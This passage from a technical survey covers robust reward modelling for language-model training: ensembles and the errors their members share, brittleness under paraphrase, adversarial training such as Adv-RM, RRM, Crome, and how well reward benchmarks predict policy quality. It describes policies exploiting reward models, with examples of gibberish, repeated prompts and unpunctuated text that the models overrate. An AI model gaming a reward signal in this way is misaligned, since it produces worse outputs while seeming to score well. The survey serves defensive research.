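average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between models. Disagreement among the scores can detect only these errors too, so it doesn't reveal errors that all the models share.

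No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If three reward models each give a response 7 points, the response may deserve 7, or it may deserve 4 and all three may have overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is identical too. Afrin and Shihab prove this generally. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or a program that checks the answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

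When a stronger reward model stands in for true quality, its random errors look exactly like errors that the whole ensemble shares. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, but measuring it against a stand-in whose errors had variance 1 gave 1.626. Using two stand-ins corrected this, giving 0.623. The correction works only if the two stand-ins make independent errors, which is more plausible for a human and a program than for two language models.

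### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured how much the errors of five released reward models overlap. Three of the models were based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used a separate reward model from the Llama family as a stand-in for true quality. Four of the five, drawn from all three families, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. This estimate may be too low, because noise in the stand-in adds to the apparent overlap, or too high, because errors that the stand-in shares with the four don't show up in the comparison.

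They cite a similar result by Kohli, who found that nine language-model judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

With 32 candidates per prompt, using these four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement in the winner's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one small language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The ensemble's selections improved only modestly. Their loss of quality compared with the best available candidate fell from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the same two models. The audit did not pair the results by prompt, so these comparisons are only descriptive.

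A more careful test used GSM8K, where the correct answers are known. The researchers tried every combination of the five reward models on 32 answers per problem. Selecting by the mean score of all five models gave a correct answer on 10.0 per cent of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5 per cent for a single model picked in advance on other problems. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules both reached 10.8 per cent, but neither differed significantly from the mean. The mean of all five beat the models' average individual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

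These figures come from a hard case, in which the language model had only 360 million parameters and got 3 per cent of its attempts right. Most problems therefore had no correct answer to select. About 37 per cent of the test problems had a correct answer among the attempts, but even the ensembles usually failed to select it.

The audit also shows that outside evidence is hard to find for open-ended tasks. Two reward models from different families, used as stand-ins for quality, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer who checked an ensemble's writing advice against one of these models could reach the opposite conclusion with the other.

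### Format cues that all members learned

The same reasoning applies to brittleness. Suppose a paraphrase changes the scores of five members by independent random amounts, typically 1 point each. The mean score then typically changes by 0.45 points, or by 0.82 points if the changes have a correlation of 0.6.

Now suppose all five members learned to add 2 points for a boxed answer. The mean and the lowest score both rise by 2. The variance stays the same, so the variance penalty doesn't change. The score from the formula by Hahami and colleagues also rises by exactly 2 at every value of β. No setting of these rules can remove a bonus that all the members give equally.

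Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share misleading cues, because they learn from the same accidental patterns. Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to avoid this, since several released models were trained on the same public datasets. In reWordBench, answer format affected some reward models much more than others, so an ensemble of dissimilar models might dilute that cue. Paraphrasing hurt most of the models, so an ensemble might help less there, though the models may have failed on different pairs.

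A paraphrase test can find brittleness that several reward models share, without any new labels. If an edit leaves the quality of a response unchanged, any change in its score is error. If the edit changes three reward models' scores by −1.0, −0.9 and −1.1, averaging will keep the error, while changes of +1, −1 and 0 would cancel. The test depends on knowing that the edits preserve quality, so its results are unreliable if they don't.

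The developer should therefore run the brittleness tests on the combined score as well as on each reward model. The experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues measured output quality under optimisation, not whether scores stay stable when text is paraphrased, so their gains don't show that an ensemble is less brittle.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring a response with five reward models takes five times as much computation as scoring it with one. If each model has 7 billion parameters stored at 16-bit precision, the weights of all five occupy about 70 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14 for one. Pretraining each member separately, which helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, takes far more computation still, more than most developers have. Several methods are designed to keep some of the benefit with less computation or memory.

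| Method | Training | Passes through the network per response | Measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| J separate reward models | J full fine-tuning runs | J | Yes |
| One network with J output heads | One network and J small heads | 1 | Yes, between heads |
| One network with J sets of adapters | J sets of small add-on weights | J | Yes |
| Averaged weights | J full fine-tuning runs | 1 | No |
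| Merged experts | One run of a larger network, then a short calibration | 1 | No |

The way to get several reward scores that takes the least compute is to share almost all of the network between them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network with 1.3 billion parameters three output heads, each a single linear layer. In PPO, this reached about the same gold reward as three complete reward models. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, while each complete model needed three. But linear heads can differ only in how they weigh the same internal features, so if a paraphrase changes those features, every head receives the changed features.

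In weight averaging, used in a method called WARM, the developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages their weights into one model. This gives exactly the mean of their scores if the models differ only in a linear output layer on a fixed network, but only approximates it if the whole network is fine-tuned. The developer has to train several models but scores each response only once. With one score per response, the developer can't measure disagreement, and so can't use the worst case or the variance penalty.

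Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside a single network. They make eight copies, called experts, of certain layers of a language model. One expert processes every word, and a small router selects which of the other seven also process it. After training the model on preferences, they merge the eight experts into one by weighted averaging. The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets how the rest is divided among the others.

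In PPO with a reward model of 1.1 billion parameters, versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models or WARM with three. The gold score still fell after its peak, except that with six active experts it generally kept rising in the unmerged version. It fell in the merged one, so merging may have removed some protection. The result also depended on the weight of the always-active expert; when that weight was 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell.

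All the reward models in this comparison were weak. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the ordinary one ranked only 44.6 per cent correctly, worse than guessing, and the best merged version ranked 57.6 per cent correctly. It is unclear whether a strong reward model would gain as much from merging. The gold model had also trained on the same preference data.

### Comparing measures of uncertainty

An ensemble is one of several ways to estimate how far a score can be trusted. *RewardUQ* compares four of them:

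- several small output heads on a fixed network
- several sets of adapters, which are small add-on weights that adjust every layer
- repeated scoring with dropout
- a Bayesian output layer, which treats its own weights as uncertain

The Bayesian layer needs only one pass through the network. Its uncertainty estimate is high when the network's internal features for a response point in a direction that the training comparisons barely covered. The adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, while they tested the other two methods on models with up to 32 billion.

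Each method gives a range for every score. A verdict on a pair counts as confident if the two ranges don't overlap. The ranking measure rewards confident verdicts that are right and penalises confident ones that are wrong:

(confident and right)/(right + 0.2 · wrong) − (confident and wrong)/(wrong + 0.2 · right)

Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident in 400 of its correct rankings and 20 of its 200 wrong ones. It scores 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42. If it were confident in 100 of the wrong ones, it would score 0.20. Because the test pairs come with correct answers, the measure penalises errors that all members share, which measuring disagreement alone would not detect.

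No method was consistently best on RewardBench. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. When training started from a general language model, the small heads and the Bayesian layer did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the network itself. The heads and the Bayesian layer improved greatly when training started from an existing reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

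Starting from an existing reward model takes little compute, but every head inherits the features that model learned, including any format cues. The heads may therefore agree where the original model was wrong. The comparison used standard benchmark wording and no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which uncertainty estimate would stay reliable once a policy starts to exploit it.

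## Training a reward model to be more robust

An ensemble keeps any error that all its members learned from the same preference data. To remove such an error, a developer has to change what the reward model learns by adding training examples, changing the loss, or both. Most methods for doing this use texts whose relative quality is known without annotation, such as a response and its paraphrase, and penalise the reward model when its scores conflict with that known ranking or equivalence.

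### Paraphrase regularisation

Wu and colleagues train a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. They start from the regression loss for a human rating s and have a language model write a paraphrase, y′, of every response in the training data. The new loss is the average of

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10. They compare it with simply adding each paraphrase to the data under the original's rating:

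loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

Both losses are zero when both texts score s, but they tolerate different mistakes. Suppose the rating is 4.

| Score of original | Score of paraphrase | Loss with paraphrases as data | Regularised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the reward model can't produce the scores in the first row, adding paraphrases as data favours a correct score of 4 for the original and an inconsistent 3 for the paraphrase. Regularisation favours 3 for both. This consistent error may do less harm in best-of-n, because the ranking is still correct if every response to a prompt scores one point too low.

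Adding paraphrases to the training data penalises inconsistent scores only weakly. If m is the average error on a text and its paraphrase, and d is the gap between their scores, the summed squared error is 2m² + d²/2. This gives the gap a weight of 0.5, compared with 10 under regularisation.

Regularisation assumes that a paraphrase deserves the same score as the original. If the paraphrase drops a useful detail, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore that detail. The model can also reduce the gap between the two scores by becoming less sensitive to all wording, including wording that affects quality.

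Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on HelpSteer2, which consists mostly of open-ended conversations. They paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing the prompts did worse in early tests. The table gives ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on the edited pairs of reWordBench.

| Category | Standard training | Paraphrases as data | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
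| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3% | 93.0 → 80.8% | 90.5 → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1% | 67.5 → 54.6% | 66.4 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3% | 79.8 → 72.6% | 78.9 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9% | 85.2 → 67.0% | 84.9 → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle, regularisation reduced the drop in accuracy from original to edited pairs from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the edited pairs. On Safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of pair, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell further on the original pairs.

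Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the edited pairs better indicates how well a reward model will work in use, since reward models may have overfitted to the original wording. But a developer whose inputs look like ordinary RewardBench text would lose 2 to 6 points of accuracy from this training. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did not benefit because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

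The researchers also used the reward models to improve a language model's outputs. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses. In another, they fine-tuned the language model on the chosen responses and sampled from it once per prompt. Outputs from using the regularised reward model beat those from using the standard one in up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged these comparisons. If it tends to drop a certain kind of detail when it paraphrases, the regularised reward model learns to ignore that detail, and the judge may ignore it too. The win rate would then overstate the improvement a person would see.

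Judges of this kind also tend to favour long answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The regularised model won 58 and 57 per cent of pairs in the two best-of-64 tests and 52 per cent after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so there could easily be no real difference after fine-tuning.

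### Training on overrated responses

A developer can also search for responses that the reward model overrates and add them to the training data as losing answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates this search with a method called Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy to find responses that one reward model, R₁, scores high and another, R₂, scores very low.

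Both scores are first put on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversarial policy then earns

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt

and R₁ minus a large constant otherwise. The researchers tried λ of 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10, a good response that both models score at 1.5 earns −13.5, while one that R₁ scores at 0.5 and R₂ at −3 earns 30.5. The policy therefore only needs to keep R₁ above average and can devote the rest of its effort to finding text that R₂ rejects.

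The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree far more than usual. They pair each with an ordinary response that scored above average and label the ordinary one as better, so no person has to judge the pair. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses resemble one another.

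The labels depend on R₂ being right when the two models strongly disagree. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between this disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Disagreement was therefore good evidence of low quality only when it was extreme. Like any ensemble, the method misses responses that both models overrate.

The attack worked on three released reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attempt counted as a success if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than the ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

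| Reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Example of overrated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish within a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

Most of these are failures to detect bad text, which a paraphrase test would not reveal. An attack that replaced words with synonyms is closer to a brittleness test, and the human annotators judged that it succeeded in 13 to 20 per cent of cases.

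Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against reward models with 8 billion parameters. When they measured quality with a gold model, Adv-RM raised the best score only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. When they used human preference data and language-model judges, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. So Adv-RM would help little if a developer can measure quality and stop at the peak, but it would leave much more room for error if they have to guess when to stop.

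Adv-RM took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF in this set-up (672 GPU-hours versus 224), because each round of attack and retraining used about as much as a complete RLHF run.

### Combining several kinds of attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, make many small edits during training instead of running a separate adversarial policy. They combine four kinds:

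- random changes to characters and words, such as swaps and deletions
- word replacements chosen with the reward model's own gradients, which estimate the replacement that would raise the score most
- an unrelated sentence inserted into the response
- small shifts in the numerical representation of the input, in the direction that most increases the training loss

For the first three, the researchers add a penalty proportional to

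max(0, r(x, edited y) − r(x, y))²

The penalty applies only when the edit raises the score. If a response scores 3 and its misspelled version scores 4, the penalty is 1, before weighting. If the misspelled version scores 2, there is no penalty, since a reader might also mark it down. The loss therefore requires only that the edit doesn't improve the response, which is a safe assumption for a random typing error. For the numerical shifts, the method adds the ordinary preference loss on the shifted input.

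Tamber and colleagues tested reward models with 3 billion parameters on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. For the first three attacks in the table, a search program edited the worse response until it outscored the better one or 512 steps had passed, trying 256 candidate edits at each step. The number in brackets is the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512. An inserted sentence counts as a success if it raised the better response's score. The last column is average accuracy on ordinary preference tests.

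| Trained on | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| All four kinds of edit | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

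Such a large search will defeat almost any reward model, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Combined training nearly tripled the number of steps for two of the attacks. Swaps that a language model proposed to fit the context still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. However, the success criterion depends only on scores, so an attack can count as successful even if dozens of swaps have changed the text's meaning.

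For RLHF, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against 8-billion-parameter reward models, some with the combined training and some without. They used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts from WildBench and Arena-Hard. The table gives the results for medium-strength adversarial training.

| KL penalty, β | Combined training won | Tie | Standard training won |
|---|---|---|---|
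| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The policies trained against the robust reward models won 52 and 54 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, which are small but statistically significant advantages. They also stayed closer to the reference policy, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they did better. With the standard reward model, strengthening the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, by raising β from 0.01 to 0.02, lowered the win rate over the untrained policy from 55.5 to 52.5 per cent.

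A stronger version of the combined training produced a reward model that fitted held-out preferences worse than the standard one. Policies trained against it still beat those trained against the standard reward model, by similar margins. A developer who chose a reward model by its loss on ordinary preference pairs would have rejected the more strongly trained one.

This experiment bears more directly on brittleness than the RLHF experiments described earlier, because the training targeted unstable scores. But the combined training also changed what the reward models learned about quality, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from stability. It also doesn't show whether stability under paraphrase would have the same effect, because the researchers left out paraphrases after finding that they helped so little.

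### Moving responses to other prompts

The methods above need someone to choose the edits or build the attack. Robust reward model training (RRM; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead reuses responses from elsewhere in the preference data. It relies on the fact that a response's relevance depends on the prompt, while its length, bold text and stock phrases do not.

RRM adds two kinds of response pairs to the training data. The first kind contains a response to the prompt and a response to a different prompt, with the relevant one labelled as better. A reward model that ignores the prompt and scores responses by their number of bullet points will get many of these pairs wrong. The second kind contains two responses to other prompts, labelled as a tie.

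For a reward model that scores one response at a time, the loss on a tie is

loss = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If two irrelevant responses differ only in that one has bold text, and the reward model adds 2 points for bold, the loss rises to 1.13. Training therefore reduces the bonus without anyone having to name bold text as a problem.

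The tie label is sometimes wrong. RRM treats a fluent irrelevant response and a garbled irrelevant one as equally good, because clear writing and correct grammar don't depend on the prompt either. Liu and colleagues argue from a causal diagram that the added pairs entirely remove the influence of such features. Their argument doesn't rule out that a network learns to ignore bold text in irrelevant responses but still rewards it in relevant ones.

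The researchers started with 700,000 preference pairs. Each can produce 14 new ones, but most of these are too easy to be useful. They therefore took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left 2.4 million pairs in total. They trained a model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads both responses together, and its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard but fell by 4 on Reasoning.

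They also used the reward models to pick best-of-n responses and to choose training pairs for DPO. The table compares the ordinary reward model with RRM on AlpacaEval 2, where the policy's responses are judged against GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if both responses were equally long.

| Use | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
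|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 50.1 → 53.2% | 36.9 → 47.7% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 57.6 → 63.0% | 40.5 → 62.8% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 41.1 → 43.3% | 33.5 → 52.5% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

The ordinary win rates rose by only 2 to 5 points. The much larger gains in the other column mostly reflect shorter responses, so RRM most clearly helped here by reducing a length bias. Leaving out the ties made little difference to the DPO results, which suggests that the pairs of relevant and irrelevant responses produced most of the improvement.

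In another test, the researchers introduced a bias by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses. They then added the same opening at random to some best-of-n candidates. RRM selected candidates with the opening less often than the ordinary reward model did.

### Changing one quality at a time

RRM teaches a reward model to prefer relevant responses, but a relevant response can still be wrong. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that differ in a specific attribute of quality, such as factual accuracy or clarity. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible.

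For example, an original answer might correctly explain why the sky is blue, while a rewrite attributes the colour to reflection from the sea, in the same tone and at about the same length. The reward model trains on the pair with the original marked as better, and it can't pick the original by counting words or headings.

Rewrites can change more than the intended quality. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model might learn to reward the length. Crome therefore pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie, using the same tie loss as above. Clarity hardly matters when neither answer addresses the question, so the tie should remove credit for the extra length. Crome does the same with the original preference pairs. Like RRM, it keeps only the new pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model.

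*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant attributes and Crome as strengthening that of relevant ones, although Crome's ties do some of both. Crome depends on the language model listing the right attributes and making real improvements when asked to. Its supporting theorem also assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one attribute.

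The researchers used Crome and an ordinary reward model to select responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT, and GPT-4 compared the two reward models' choices. At n = 4, Crome's choice won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 14 per cent, with the rest tied. At n = 32, it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent. Excluding ties, its win rate was about two-thirds at both values of n.

### Keeping scores centred

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add no training text. They trace part of the problem to the Bradley-Terry loss, which never quite reaches zero. Even when the better response already scores 5 points higher, the loss is 0.007, and training can lower it further by widening the gap.

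A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its internal features, so the model can widen the gap between two responses' scores by making the features larger. Hong and colleagues find that the overall size of the features then varies too much between responses, which they call the main source of overfitting. An unfamiliar response with unusually large features could receive an extreme score regardless of its quality.

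Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pulls the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero. This is looser than the penalty Eisenstein and colleagues used, which applies to each pair separately. If one pair scores 8 and 2 and another scores −3 and −7, the batch sums to zero and incurs no penalty, but the pairwise penalty would apply to both pairs because they sum to 10 and −10. Scores of 50 and −50 also cancel, so the batch-wise penalty doesn't directly rule out extreme scores, and its effect on them is an experimental finding.

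Hong and colleagues tested their reward models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models, and the penalty improved results in all four combinations. It also raised accuracy on RM-Bench's difficult comparisons by more than 5 per cent over plain Bradley-Terry training. After reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's responses were 40 per cent shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7 per cent higher.

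These tests measure how well the reward model generalizes to new text. Better generalization could reduce brittleness, but the tests don't measure brittleness itself. The benefit also may not carry over to other set-ups. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested the per-pair penalty at several strengths and left it out of the default recipe.

### Results on shared tests

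No shared test covers all of these methods, and comparing scores across papers would be misleading because the starting models and training data differ. The Crome researchers, however, trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on the same preferences, starting from Gemma-2-9B-IT. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and on their own reconstruction of reWordBench. In the version below, Gemma-3-27B wrote the altered answers.

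| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Most of the reduction in the accuracy drop came from RRM. Crome was about 3 points more accurate than RRM on both tests, so its advantage looks more like a general improvement in judging answers than greater stability. Some of that improvement may come from Gemma-3-27B, which is three times the size of the reward model and supplied knowledge that RRM did not receive. Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench was twice as large when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers.

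RRM did better than Crome on Chat Hard, though, with 69.2 per cent accuracy against 65.8, when the reward models scored one response at a time. Both methods raised average accuracy on unedited pairs, whereas paraphrase regularisation lowered it, probably because the two methods add pairs with a clear winner, while paraphrase regularisation only requires a text and its paraphrase to get similar scores.

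Bukharin and colleagues ran the best direct comparison for reinforcement learning, testing Adv-RM against RRM and two ways of combining an ensemble. They found that RRM performed well, but training stayed stable for longer with Adv-RM. Adv-RM and RRM find different errors, so a developer could use both.

A developer with little computing power could reasonably try RRM first, since it only rearranges existing text. However, it more than tripled the training data in the original experiment. The sum-to-zero penalty takes even less work. Paraphrase regularisation requires generating one text per response, and Crome requires a capable model to write several altered answers.

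### Edits that were not in the training data

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that training a reward model on one kind of edit can also protect it against others. They trained only on paraphrases, yet on Chat Hard the average drop under all the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Stronger regularisation also helped when the better response was copied in front of the prompt, an edit that looks nothing like a paraphrase.

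Oddly, the drop under paraphrasing hardly changed on Chat Hard, going from 6.6 to 6.4 points, possibly because the test also paraphrased the prompts and the training did not. Regularisation also lowered accuracy on the original pairs, so the figures for the other edits somewhat overstate the transfer.

Crome was not trained on any of reWordBench's edits either. It was more accurate than the other reward models on 21 of the 23 edits in the reconstruction when Gemini wrote the answers, and on 18 when the weaker Gemma wrote them.

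Tamber and colleagues found much less transfer from training on paraphrases. They trained reward models at several strengths and measured the rank correlation between training strength and resistance to each attack. When they trained on character and word edits, the correlation was 0.86 for gradient-guided swaps and 0.67 for plausible word swaps. When they trained on paraphrases, it was between 0.01 and 0.14 for all three word-level attacks.

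The two studies' results may differ because they tested different things. Wu and colleagues applied one fixed edit, usually to both responses, while Tamber and colleagues searched thousands of edits to the worse response for any that worked. Training on paraphrases may make typical scores more stable but leave rare, exploitable errors in place. Best-of-n with a large n and reinforcement learning both favor high-scoring responses, so the search test may be more relevant to them.

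Training against one kind of attack can also fail to protect against another. Training on small numerical shifts made reward models harder to fool with word swaps but did not reliably help against inserted sentences. In rerankers, which score search results by relevance, stronger training on character and word edits was associated with a higher success rate for sentence insertions.

Adv-RM doesn't depend on a list of edits, but it finds only the weaknesses that its adversarial policy and second reward model can expose. The attack fails after two rounds, which shows only that the reward model resists this particular attack. Weaknesses also differ between reward models, since attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

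To test whether robustness transfers to new kinds of edit, a developer should hold out whole kinds from training, not just some examples of each. For example, a reward model trained on paraphrases and typos could be tested on translations, Markdown changes and inserted sentences. After adversarial training, the developer can repeat the attack with a different second reward model, which may expose errors that the original two models shared.

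## Checking whether a more robust reward model gives better outputs

A reward model that passes more edit tests is worth using only if it leads to better responses. Few researchers have measured both test scores and response quality, and the largest such studies tested ordinary ranking accuracy, not robustness. Their results still give a good idea of how far to trust any test score.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

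*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder, 1,865-prompt successor to RewardBench. In most of its six subject areas, a reward model must pick the one good response from four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests, which included mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their best-of-16 results was 0.87. The 95 per cent interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 models were independent, but the researchers had trained some of them from the same few starting models.

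The 16 responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy. The researchers chose it because stronger policies gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model mattered less. Scores on the benchmark may therefore be less predictive of best-of-n results with a strong policy.

They also trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

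| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, training prompts from another dataset | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

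The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Their starting model and the policy descend from the same Llama base model, yet the mismatch between them was still associated with a loss of several points. The result was the same at a second KL penalty strength. The experiments covered only one policy and one mismatched starting model, so the size of the effect could differ for other models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the reward model itself.

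Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the result after PPO is 0.72. It drops to 0.21 without the worst reward model, and it is slightly negative among the nine in the first row. The benchmark can therefore be used to identify a terrible reward model for PPO, but it is little help in choosing among decent ones.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the source of the candidate pools in the earlier best-of-n study, was the first reward model benchmark that its makers checked against people's opinions of the trained models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to build nine sets of preference pairs from the same 128,000 responses. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed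 models. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

The original model scored 1178, and the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the Arena's scale, the best policy's 38-point lead over the original model means winning about 55 per cent of votes against it. Even the best reward model therefore produced only a modest gain, and four of the nine produced none.

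Ranking accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weaker subject areas instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, but nine reward models are too few to establish that difference. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. If so, a reward model's result on its worst kind of edit may matter more than its average over all edits.

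Other measures predicted the outcome much less well. How well a reward model ranked whole language models had almost no correlation with the outcome, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. The researchers had picked reward models that were already near the top of RewardBench, so the scores varied little and gave little basis for prediction.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, and the best result among many tends to look better than it is. The preference pairs and the final votes came from the same website, which probably raised the correlation. DPO on responses written in advance also gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model than PPO does.

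### Robustness scores and results after training

No study from 2026 appears to compare the robustness scores of several reward models with the quality of the policies trained against them. The closest experiment, by Tamber and colleagues, changed robustness and other qualities together.

The closest evidence from a range of reward models comes from *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores style. It found that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. But Malik and colleagues also list RM-Bench scores for their 17 PPO runs, which follow the same pattern as scores on their own benchmark. The three highest scores belong to the mismatched reward models that barely helped. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the one with the lowest RM-Bench score produced the best policy, though all nine policies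 were within 1.2 points of one another.

Two studies from 2026 looked for a better measure of reward models than accuracy, the share of correct choices. *R-Align* (2026) examined generative reward models, which write out reasons for their choice. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated at 0.37 with results after RLHF, compared with 0.95 for a score that also judged the reasons. The low correlation is weak evidence against accuracy, because accuracy ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent across the reward models. Still, the result is consistent with the worry about brittle shortcuts, since a reward model that picks the right answer because of its formatting would pass an accuracy test but fail a test of its reasons.

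Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that many ranking errors do no harm in reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy's responses score 5 on average, and the reward model gives a good response 3 and a worse one 4. The ranking is wrong, but training discourages both responses. If the scores were 6 and 7, training would reinforce the worse response more strongly than the good one. Their "harm-aware" accuracy therefore excludes an error when every worse response scores below the policy's average.

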